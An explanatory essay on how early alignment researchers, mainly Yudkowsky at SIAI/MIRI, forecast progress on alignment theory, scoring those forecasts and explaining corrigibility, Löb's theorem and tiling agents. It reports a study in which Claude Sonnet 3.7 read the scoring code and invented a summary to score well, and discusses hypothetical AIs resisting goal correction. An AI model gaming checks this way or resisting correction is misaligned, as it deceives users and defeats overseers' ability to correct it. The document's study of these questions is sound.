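# Early expectations about the pace of alignment theory, and what happened

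## What alignment theory is and how its progress can be judged

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment theory is knowledge of how to do this that also covers systems nobody has built yet. It includes knowing why a method works, so that people can tell where it will stop working. The hard case is a system more capable than its makers, because they can't check its work simply by looking at it.

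Sustained work on the hard case began around 2000 with a very small group, some of whom expected to have the theory within a decade. More than 25 years later, nobody has it. How much we can learn about the problem from this depends on how many people worked on it, exactly what they predicted, and what would have counted as success.

### A goal met and a purpose defeated

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a small case of an AI going wrong in the relevant way. The researchers gave language models a set of tasks, each in its own text file, and asked for all the answers in a single output file. The file for one task, summarizing an article, was empty. They said in the prompt that code would score the work, checking only loosely that every task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run Claude Sonnet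 3.7, which Anthropic released in early 2025, found the empty file, opened the scoring code and saw that only the format counted. It then got a high score by making up a summary of an article that did not exist.

The stated goal was a well-formed answer to every task, and the unstated purpose was to produce answers people could rely on. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for meeting a stated goal without serving its purpose. The same study has other examples, such as a sales assistant that is short of its quarterly quota and can reach it by logging a colleague's sale as its own. All the leading models in the study gamed their instructions at least some of the time in most of its eight settings.

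Anyone could fix the summary test in a minute by making the code reject answers to empty files, which is partly why the general problem is easy to underrate. The fix works because a person noticed the empty file, and someone has to notice the next loophole too. If the system is better at finding loopholes than the people who write the checks, patching them one at a time is a poor strategy.

### Who worked on it, and with what money

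The early work centred on the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher then twenty years old, founded it in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute listed its purpose on tax forms up to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

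"Friendly AI" was the group's name both for an AI that reliably benefits people and for the research on building one. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that would make an AI benevolent. Yudkowsky summed up the subject as "goal architectures for benevolence" in an early announcement, which appeared as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Friendliness is a stricter requirement than alignment, since an AI that faithfully served a malicious owner would be aligned but not Friendly. The research was also part of the institute's plan to build a seed AI, one that starts below human level and redesigns itself until it is above it. The institute's 2010 target date was for that machine. The aim of developing a theory continued after the plan to build the machine ended. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page describes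 work toward "a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs".

Hardly anyone else was working on the problem. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which opened in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large risks of many kinds. Researchers in machine ethics, who held a symposium that year, mostly asked how machines with much weaker abilities should behave.

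*SIAI—An Examination* (2011) is a prospective donor's review of SIAI's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. All the research grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky, and at the end of 2004 the institute held about $32,000. It received substantial funding only from 2006 on. In 2007, three donors, including PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. But a good part of the new budget went to outreach, with $101,577 spent in 2007 on the institute's public conference, the Singularity Summit.

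Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed SIAI staff, and his notes give the fullest account of who did what. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had four full-time employees, who were paid $226,000 in total, and three more people who received room, board and $1,500 a month. Yudkowsky, who was paid $80,000, was writing two books about rationality. Michael Vassar, who was paid $60,000, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects like nutrition. Two others were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. The visiting fellows were "working on modeling friendliness" and on why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. The staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project, which might cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork was done and they had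 a team.

So the budget overstates the effort on theory. In a 2011 online discussion of SIAI's standards, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, a participant familiar with the institute's work wrote that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the technical work and Marcello Herreshoff a smaller part, and that blogs and a book had taken up much of Yudkowsky's time for several years. The writing was partly meant to recruit a team, but another participant observed that it had not yet brought SIAI one full-time Friendly AI researcher. The whole technical effort of the 2000s probably amounted to one or two people's working time, with a few collaborators for stretches.

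The field stayed small at first. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the combined 2014 spending of MIRI and FHI, which did almost all the work that year, at $1.75 million, and the whole field's 2016 spending at about $6.6 million. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025. Its estimates for earlier years are too high because it assumes each organisation has had its present headcount since it was founded. For 2015 it gives about 50 people, while one reader who remembered that year guessed at most 30. Most of the growth was not in the kind of theory SIAI had in mind. The groups listed under agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealised agents, had eight full-time equivalents between them in 2025. By then, according to the list, MIRI's technical work had ended.

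These numbers affect how to interpret any missed date. If two people working part-time fail to solve a problem in ten years, that is weak evidence that the problem is hard. It is better evidence about the plan, which assumed either that the team would be larger or that a tiny team would be enough.

### Forecasts, target dates and difficulty rankings

Early remarks about the pace of the work come in three kinds, and people who quote them later tend to run them together.

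A forecast is a claim about when something will happen, or how likely it is by a given date. A standard penalty for forecasts with a probability is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the thing happened in time and 0 if it did not. If a theory did not arrive by 2010, someone who gave it an 80% chance of doing so gets a penalty of 0.64, and someone who gave it 20% gets 0.04. Unlikely things do happen, so a single score is much less informative than an average over many forecasts. Most early forecasts had no probability, so we can record only whether they were right and how far off they were. Until the event happens, we know only the minimum size of the error. A forecast in 2000 of a finished theory "within ten years" was at least sixteen years off by 2026.

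A target date is when somebody wants or needs something done. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards for superintelligent machines by 1980. They had not, but this doesn't show that Good was miscalibrated, because he had expressed a hope rather than a prediction. People also choose target dates for reasons unrelated to how long the work takes, such as when they expect the danger to arrive. A missed target therefore counts against the plan, but it counts against the speaker's judgment only to the extent that the speaker also thought success likely. That requires separate evidence, which usually exists, since few people organise their lives around a date they believe is impossible. One can also track how the target changes. If the planner postpones it by a year every year, then by the planner's own reckoning the remaining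 work has not shrunk.

A difficulty ranking is a claim that one part of a problem is easier or harder than another, and it doesn't have to include a date. The 2011 discussion of SIAI's rigour includes an example from a talk by Yudkowsky. He said that most of what one must know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human ability), and that the specifically Friendly parts are the smaller share. Scoring a ranking involves checking which part people solved first, or how far each part has come, and whether the two received comparable effort, since an "easy" part may be unsolved only because nobody worked on it.

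A ranking's division of the problem into parts can go out of date. Yudkowsky's ranking compared two bodies of knowledge, but developers have since built very capable systems without either. They trained these systems on enormous amounts of data and had nothing like a rigorous understanding of the result. Even so, rankings are often the most informative of the early statements, because a person who calls one part straightforward shows which obstacles they could see.

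### Three levels of maturity

All three kinds of statement need an agreed sense of "done". For a theory there is no launch day, so it helps to fix some levels in advance:

- Stated: the problem is precise enough that specialists can tell whether a proposed answer would solve it.
- Solved on paper: written solutions exist for the main parts, as proofs or as algorithms, and specialists accept them under stated assumptions.
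- Trusted: there is a method that specialists would rely on for a system more capable than people.

Different parts of the problem can stand at different levels at the same time. SIAI's best-known technical work of the period was in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In the 2011 discussion a participant sympathetic to it called the results "tenuous" and thought their main role was to clarify the statement of what remained to be done. That describes work on the way to a stated problem, eleven years in. (Others rated it higher. Another participant reported that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the decision theory a major advance.)

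Getting from a solution on paper to one that people can trust may be the longest step. One participant compared this to cryptography, where researchers prove that a scheme is secure and somebody then breaks it, because the proof had a mistake or because the formal definition of "secure" left out the attack. This still happened after decades of work on such definitions. The same participant suggested that proofs that an ordinary algorithm is correct fail less often, because algorithms are easy to test and "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Friendliness in an AI would be harder than security both to test and to define. If that is right, a failure can force researchers to restate a part of the problem that looked solved on paper and start it again.

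Progress in theory also differs from progress in making deployed models behave well. A company can reduce the number of invented summaries without knowing why its model invents them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two remedies of this sort, letting the model withdraw from a task it could not do and telling it not to exploit particular features of its environment. Each substantially reduced the gaming but did not end it. Behaviour can also get worse as ability improves. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) gamed its instructions between 32% and 170% more often than the version it came from. These are not theoretical results, though a good theory ought to explain them. Conversely, a theorem about idealised agents can be a real advance without changing how any chatbot in use behaves.

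Good behaviour is still evidence, but it comes from systems whose work people can check. The researchers with the empty file could spot an invented summary because they had emptied the file themselves. A more capable system might do work where nobody knows the right answer. If practical methods carry over to such systems, specialists could come to trust one with very little theory behind it. That would be excellent news for alignment, but it would not make a forecast that the mathematics would be ready by a certain year any more accurate.

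### The limits of the record

Few dated forecasts of alignment theory survive from the 2000s. Many of the surviving dates are for AI as a whole. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in a 1998 book that machines could reach human levels of intelligence by 2040, according to Timelines Wiki. Such a forecast implies a date for alignment theory only if the forecaster believed that the theory had to come before AI and that it would. Most people who forecast AI did not discuss this.

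Most of the statements about the theory itself come from one institute, and most of those from one author, Yudkowsky, who changed course several times. SIAI staff gave Karnofsky the example of Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky began and then dropped when he decided it was the wrong problem. Because one person made so many of these statements, they are not independent tests. A poor score for them would not show that researchers in general misjudge how theory will progress, since the field hardly existed at the time.

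The institute also withheld work because, its staff told Karnofsky, publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous. The published papers may therefore understate what the group knew. Its reasoning about strategy is even harder to recover. A staff member explained in the 2011 discussion that the arguments behind its decisions were scattered across dozens of conversations, most of them outside board meetings. In another thread, *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, a reader asked why a ten-year-old institute had no timeline and no progress report. The predictions left to score are mostly in essays and mailing-list posts, where writers were usually arguing for something else when they mentioned how long they expected the work to take.

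## The plan of 2000 to 2002: a self-improving AI by 2010

On 1 January 2000, about seven months before SIAI existed, Yudkowsky announced a plan on three mailing lists. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a self-improving "seed AI" to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the technological creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. The announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), gave a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". Any theory of how to make the AI safe would have to be ready by then too.

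### A deadline taken from nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wanted the project finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, though he added that this was "not the most likely date". He thought AI had to arrive by then to come before more destructive technologies, mainly nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He expected its invention to lead quickly to a war fought with nuclear or nanotechnological weapons, with a significant chance that nobody would survive. He thought a superhuman AI could prevent this if it came first.

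An appendix to the plan shows where the number came from. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress, if nobody intervened and no other breakthrough came first. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, then said recent news had moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. His estimate for AI was 2020. By these estimates, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology, and the plan was meant to close that gap. He rejected uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer) because he estimated it would arrive in 2040 and thought it would be much harder to speed up.

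The target therefore came from a guess about nanotechnology, and it did not indicate how long the work on AI would take. That guess is also one of the few early forecasts with a probability attached. The technology had not arrived by the end of 2020, so the 95% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95², or about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

The plan relied on an industry to reach a self-improving AI in ten years, because Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, as they had written Linux, using Yudkowsky's Flare language. Companies would adopt early versions because these would help programmers find bugs and make software cheaper to write. The profits would attract more developers, and eventually a nonprofit institute would fund the final seed AI and run it on rented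 supercomputers. He estimated that the project could start with about $100,000, and that $300,000 would support two developers for at least three years.

He did not think two developers could finish the project. He wrote that even a couple of dozen staff might not finish by 2010, although they probably could with unlimited time.

### From an industry to one small team

The industry was part of the plan for only eight months. On 1 September 2000, weeks after he co-founded SIAI, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A note in the April 2001 version describes the new strategy, in which a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. According to the note, the strategy changed because he understood seed AI better and a project might succeed with fewer resources than he had thought.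 The original plan would remain as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

This better understanding came from writing a design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (second version, May 2000), and nobody had tested it by building anything.

In January 2001, mailing-list member Jim Fehlinger observed that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked what he was counting on. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that the main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that the brain needs its enormous parallelism mainly because neurons are slow, at about 200 steps per second, and that a fast chip could do the same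 work in sequence. Nanotechnology and cognitive science had also advanced faster than he expected. His range still extended to 2020, but he now considered 2025 ridiculously late.

Another member, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could find the project plan, the funding and the staff. The next day, in a second *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. He then listed what remained:

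- get tax-exempt status
- work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start on it
- raise money and find highly intelligent engineers
- hire them and begin

SIAI had its tax exemption by April. It announced the development of Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, according to Timelines.

Atkins had found the weakness in the forecast. Most of its move from 2025 to 2008 depended on one person's belief that he had solved the problem of building a mind, and nobody else could check that belief because he had not written the solution down.

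The best-known version of the forecast appears in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* by Ben Garfinkel (2022), a researcher in AI governance, who dates it to 2001. He quotes Yudkowsky as expecting SIAI's AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky (2002) himself gave nearly the same numbers in *Re: When Singularity?*, a message of 22 January 2002, with a range of 2005 to 2020 and "the more likely range being 2008-2015". He later explained that the narrow range had been his real guess, and that he had widened it at both ends until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it.

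This forecast, with its range ending in 2020, had no conditions attached, and it was wrong. Once SIAI existed, Yudkowsky refused to "project" a date and instead gave a target of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody did, so we can't score that target.

### What *Creating Friendly AI* offered

Yudkowsky published version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, when he was 21. It is nearly as long as a book, and its main question is what happens when programmers give an AI the wrong goals.

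Yudkowsky gives an example of why this is hard to correct. Suppose an AI has three top-level goals and the programmers want to delete the third. Its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops them, but only two if it lets them go ahead, so stopping them is better by its current goals. This reasoning requires no malice or instinct for self-preservation, and it holds however foolish the third goal is.

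His solution was to make the AI uncertain about its goals. Under what he called external reference semantics, the AI treats its description of "Friendliness" as a hypothesis about something outside itself, much as a map describes a territory. What the programmers say is then evidence about the territory. He worked through a case in which the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It assumes that the programmers will say so 80% of the time if the action is Friendly, and will wrongly approve it 1% of the time if it isn't. When they approve, Bayes' rule gives

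P(Friendly | approval) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9986.

An objection from the programmers is equally strong evidence against the action, raising the probability that it is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%. If the programmers say nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly still rises from 90% to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one.

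With goals of this kind, the AI has its own reason to accept correction. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. An AI that cut itself off from the programmers would lose the chance to find out what was wrong with its description.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with adding a rule that the AI must please its programmers. In a series of short dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. An AI with a fixed goal refuses to change it. Another, whose goal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, offers to rewire the programmer's brain to maximize that satisfaction. A third accepts the correction, but has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation.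 Only the last AI asks before acting, because it has learned that its goals have been wrong before.

The third AI accepts the correction because it has what Yudkowsky called causal validity semantics. It regards its goal code as the product of a process that was supposed to carry out what a sane programmer wanted, so if the programmer later changes an instruction, the new version is probably more accurate. Yudkowsky intended this to let an AI repair mistakes in its basic design as well as in its list of goals.

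A related idea, shaper/anchor semantics, concerned the sources of the programmers' own moral views. If someone proposed that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count for half, almost anyone would reject the proposal, because people expect a moral exception to have a reason. An AI that understood this expectation, and the other forces shaping its programmers' judgments, could extend those judgments to cases the programmers never mentioned. It might also notice where bias had distorted them. Yudkowsky hoped that AIs built this way by different teams would end up with much the same values.

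Yudkowsky's proposed safeguards were more concrete. A "flight recorder" would log every input to the AI on fully predictable hardware, so that investigators could reconstruct its exact state at any past moment and look for when it first decided to hide something. He admitted that checking a three-year-old project might take another three years. A counter would track the AI's improvements to itself. After 50,000 improvements without human review, the AI would stop improving and call the programmers. At 51,000 it would shut itself down, and at 51,050 separate code would shut it down. Yudkowsky thought that with the right top-level goal and external reference semantics, a simple shutdown counter gave an AI a "nonzero chance" of safely getting through a sudden rise in intelligence. He argued that later on, safeguards would work only if the AI agreed with them.

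As theory, this work came close to stating the problem precisely but was far from a solution on paper. The Bayesian example works because the AI already has the concept of an external thing called Friendliness, and roughly the right figures for how the programmers' words relate to it. Both come from the programmers, who in effect tell the AI that they are reliable. Yudkowsky discussed this circularity and judged it real but not fatal. He also warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough, because without careful design the AI will pursue whatever signal changes the probabilities. But he had no test a specialist could use to tell whether a program had the real property or an imitation.

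Parts of it have lasted, though the terms "shapers" and "anchors" have mostly disappeared. Researchers now call an AI that accepts correction "corrigible", and they still explain why corrigibility is difficult in much the same way as the example of the three goals. The idea that uncertainty helps has lasted too. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues analysed a simple game in which a robot can let a person switch it off. They showed that a robot unsure of what the person wants has a reason to allow this, provided the person decides sensibly. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain. Yudkowsky's version has the same limitation, because an AI that thinks it has nothing left to learn from its programmers gains nothing by listening to them.

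### How hard Friendliness looked in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* gives no date for a finished theory, but its chapter on policy compares the difficulty of Friendliness with that of the rest of AI. Yudkowsky expected that even a project racing for the Singularity would devote at most a tenth as many programmer-hours to Friendliness as to the rest of the AI, because "there isn't that much to be done". He thought the understanding required for Friendliness might be great even compared with what AI itself required. Still, he thought that on the computers of 2001 it would take more genius to build an AI than to make it Friendly, and he hoped this would still be true when AI first became barely possible.

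Yudkowsky argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build, since developers can use brute force where they lack insight. It doesn't make Friendliness easier, because that depends on understanding, so as computers improved, Friendliness would at some point become the harder of the two problems. He concluded that delay would not make Friendliness any easier, and that the best time to create a Friendly AI was soon after computers became powerful enough for AI at all.

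He also thought that if computing power became extremely plentiful, methods like directed evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate programs and keeps the best, might do as well as deliberate design or better. Friendliness would be somewhat harder to achieve with such methods and would take up most of the programmers' effort. He wrote that humanity might survive with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

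Developers ended up doing something closer to this last case. Training differs from directed evolution, but it also uses enormous computing power in place of an understanding of how the system works. Yudkowsky deserves credit for seeing that this would make Friendliness the hard part. But his own plan was for the other case, where a small team understands its AI well enough to write it by hand, and making it Friendly adds a modest amount of work. He remained confident about parts of the problem, and in 2004 he was still calling the stability of an AI's goals straightforward.

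### The change of mind in late 2002

Yudkowsky (2008) describes how the plan ended in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In late 2002 he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and realised that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else. He decided that he had to stop and say that he wasn't ready and didn't know how to do it yet.

By then he had known about the problem of Friendly AI for more than a year and had written a very long document about it. He explains that he did not stop in 2001 because he had accepted in argument that failure was possible, but did not feel that it could happen. He had believed that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the Singularity would follow and would be too smart to go wrong. Status also mattered, because researchers who wanted to build AGI respected people who had code, or who needed only funding to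 start writing it, and had little respect for someone who said he was still working out how to build it.

He had also justified going ahead by comparing his project with others. In the 2008 essay he rejects this reasoning because even the best available project can be fatal. He writes that the only thing that would have saved him was refusing to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe.

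SIAI still planned to build an AI after 2002. Timelines records that in April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract them. A recruiting page that Garfinkel quotes as evidence of Yudkowsky's thinking in 2005 said that the theory SIAI planned to use might let the project get by with fewer people, though they would have to be brilliant. But in 2001 Yudkowsky had been willing to risk going ahead with an incomplete theory. Now the theory had to be finished before anyone wrote the AI, so its difficulty limited the whole project.

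He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This covers *The Plan to Singularity* and *Creating Friendly AI*, but the forecast of January 2002 falls just after the cutoff. The disclaimer is a good reason not to quote the early documents as his present views, but they still count toward his track record, since people usually abandon forecasts that turn out badly.

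### Whether the record should lower trust in later estimates

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than the view of any other smart person who had spent a lot of time on the subject. He listed several forecasts and arguments he considered overconfident, and the two he thought most clear-cut come from the early period. One was a guess in a 1999 essay that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would, by default, cause human extinction. The other was the belief that a small team at SIAI had a substantial chance of building AGI by about the same date.

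The nanotechnology forecast interested Garfinkel because it closely resembles the later one about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's published accounts of his mistakes focused on the wrong thing. In them, Yudkowsky explains why he took so long to see that AI was dangerous, but doesn't examine why he had been so sure about his dates and designs. That fairly describes *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which doesn't mention the failed forecast.

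Garfinkel himself raised two of the obvious objections to his list. The first was that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he finished the 1999 essay, though Garfinkel replied that twenty is not that young and that people's style of thinking at that age is likely to persist. Age is a weaker excuse for the forecast of 2005 to 2020, because Yudkowsky repeated it at 22, when he was a full-time researcher on the subject. Garfinkel also acknowledged that he had picked out bad examples and that a fuller survey would surely look better. So we can use the list to establish that Yudkowsky has made large, confident errors, but not to estimate how often he makes them or whether he makes more than other people who forecast the same things.

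In the discussion under the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that most people have a cleaner record than Yudkowsky only because they made no big claims. He said Yudkowsky had helped to identify a serious problem years before almost anyone else took it seriously, and that many researchers had since moved toward his view. Ngo thought a mixed record was to be expected from someone working in a new field. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still give the corrected view a good deal of weight, because such a thinker mainly helps others see which ideas to take seriously.

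Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily have reliable probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, showed why the probabilities can matter to anyone dividing money between preventing extinction from AI and preventing it from engineered pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, the pandemic work matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, that work loses less than half its value.

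The record of 2000 to 2002 supports Garfinkel on dates. Yudkowsky moved his forecast by many years because of an untested design, and the change made his own work seem more urgent and more likely to succeed. It's less clear which way to adjust his estimates of risk. His nanotechnology forecast was too pessimistic, but his main error about AI safety was to think it much easier than it was. Correcting only for that error would leave someone more worried about AI than Yudkowsky was in 2001.

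## Keeping goals stable under self-modification: called straightforward in 2004

By 2004 Yudkowsky believed that someone had to finish the theory before anyone built the AI, and he had a view about which parts would be hard. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided Friendly AI into three problems:

- keeping "a well-specified abstract invariant" fixed while the AI modifies its own goal system, which he called "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint"
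- choosing something nice for the AI to do, which he put about midway in difficulty (most of the essay is a proposal about this)
- designing an invariant "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species", which he called "the hard part"

An invariant is whatever stays the same through every change, and here it is the AI's ultimate goal. Yudkowsky's examples of the hard part are AIs that keep a bad goal. An AI that values presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

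The essay also lists ways to wipe out humanity. In one, a programmer builds an AI that improves itself by deduction, with a probability of about 100% that each step preserves the invariant, but the chosen invariant doesn't do what the programmer thinks it does. So Yudkowsky pictured stability as something an AI could prove, though he didn't claim to have the proof, and he thought a project might get that far and still fail.

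His expecting one is understandable, because an AI judges a proposed change by its current goals and so rejects any rewrite that would change them, as in his 2001 example of the three goals.

But this shows only that the AI would want to keep its goals. It must also be able to tell which rewrites keep them, and be right almost every time. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal is intact after a million rewrites is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. After ten million, it is about 0.005%. Ordinary testing is unlikely to get the error rate low enough, especially when the new version will face situations the old one never met. Mathematical proof looks like the obvious tool, but it runs into difficulty immediately.

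### Löb's theorem

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it finds a proof that the action is safe. The proof must be in T, a formal theory that can express arithmetic and whose axioms and rules are precise enough for a computer to check every proof. The AI is considering whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule.

It can't check the successor's actions one by one. If it could work out in advance everything the successor would do, the successor would not be much of an improvement. It needs a general argument:

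1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves about safety is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

Since the AI acts only on proofs in T, T must prove that its own safety proofs are right. That is, for every statement P of the form "this action is safe", T must prove □P → P, where □P means "T proves P".

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal theory T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" (□P → P) only if it can already prove P. An AI that reasons in T can therefore justify relying on T's proof of a statement only when it could have proved the statement directly.

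A technique of Kurt Gödel's lets us construct a sentence S that T proves is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Now suppose T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves S, then T proves □S → P, because S is equivalent to that.
2. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, because it can check the proof.
3. Combining these, if T proves S, then T proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □S → □P.
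4. T proves □P → P by assumption, so T proves □S → P.
5. That is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S, and by checking that proof it also proves □S.
6. From □S and □S → P, T proves P.

So if T could prove that all its own safety proofs were correct, it would prove that every action is safe, including unsafe ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

### A program that rejects its own copy

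*Working through a small tiling result* (James Payor, 2025) uses a toy case in which someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts some other program as its successor. We want the program and every later program in the line to take the chocolate. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

The natural design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. If T's proofs are reliable, Bot is good. But suppose someone offers Bot an exact copy of itself. To accept, it needs a proof in T that Bot is good, which comes down to a proof that

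for every program Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good.

Now let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T would have to prove that if T proves this program good, the program is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that the program is good, which is false. So if T is reliable, the proof Bot needs doesn't exist, and Bot turns down its own copy.

A person can see that the copy is fine because they trust T. We can give a program the same trust by adding it as an axiom. Let T₀ be the original theory, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A Bot that uses T₃ can accept one that uses T₂, which can accept one that uses T₁, which can accept one that uses T₀. The last Bot can still accept a program that takes the chocolate and rejects all successors, so the sequence stops there.

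Each successor must therefore reason with a weaker theory than its parent. Starting a million levels up allows a million generations. Even starting at an infinite level doesn't allow an endless line of successors, since any descending sequence of such levels stops after finitely many steps. It would be odd for an AI that gets smarter with every rewrite to have to accept weaker mathematics each time.

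### Tiling agents and the danger of too much trust

Nine years after the ranking, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a formal treatment, which Yudkowsky (2013) announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* as an early draft of about 20,000 words. They had refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

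The paper shows that the most direct way of formalising such an agent runs into the Löbian obstacle, and that technical devices can get around it. One device, due to Benja Fallenstein, adds to T a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If T proves a claim about κ, the agent may assume that the claim is true of κ − 1, as long as κ is above zero. An agent that must prove its actions keep things safe for κ steps can then trust a successor with the same rule for κ − 1 steps, and its own action covers the remaining step. The successor uses the same theory, so the theory no longer gets formally weaker.

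This lets an agent approve its own copy, but the guarantee covers only κ steps, and κ doesn't correspond to anything in the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they had only partly dealt with the underlying puzzles. Their agents could handle a partly unknown environment, provided it was deterministic. Their extension to agents that reason with probabilities was crude and left open what rule such an agent should use when it modifies itself.

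A system that trusts itself too much fails in a different way. In another note from 2013, Yudkowsky described an agent that has to press a button at some point, no matter when. It knows that its successor will act only if it has proved that somebody will eventually press the button. If the agent trusts such proofs completely, it can conclude that somebody will press the button, and leave the pressing to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. An adequate theory has to let the agent trust a successor enough to build it, but not so much that the agent can put off its goal forever.

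Payor's toy case has a neater solution, which another writer had suggested about 13 years earlier. It redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only *provably* good successors. A Bot that uses this definition accepts a successor only when it has a proof that the successor is good. To show that Bot is good, T now needs to prove only that if a successor is provably good, then it is provably good, which is trivial, so Bot accepts its copy.

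Payor calls the fix brittle. Bot rejects a successor that accepts a proof that a proof exists, although such a successor is no more dangerous than Bot if T is reliable. The fix works by adding one more layer of proof just before another search for proofs, so it doesn't adapt easily to other settings. It does let the new Bot accept a Bot of the original design, but the new Bot still has no general trust in its own theory. Payor suspects that the difficulties with Löb's theorem arise from formal systems that don't properly account for self-knowledge, in which case more patches like this won't solve the problem.

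### Replacing certainty with probability

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that it doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. This suggested building an agent whose beliefs about its own beliefs are slightly inexact.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed in the same year, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, that such beliefs can be consistent. They considered a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a mathematical language, including sentences about P itself. They proved that some P satisfies this rule for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

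if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

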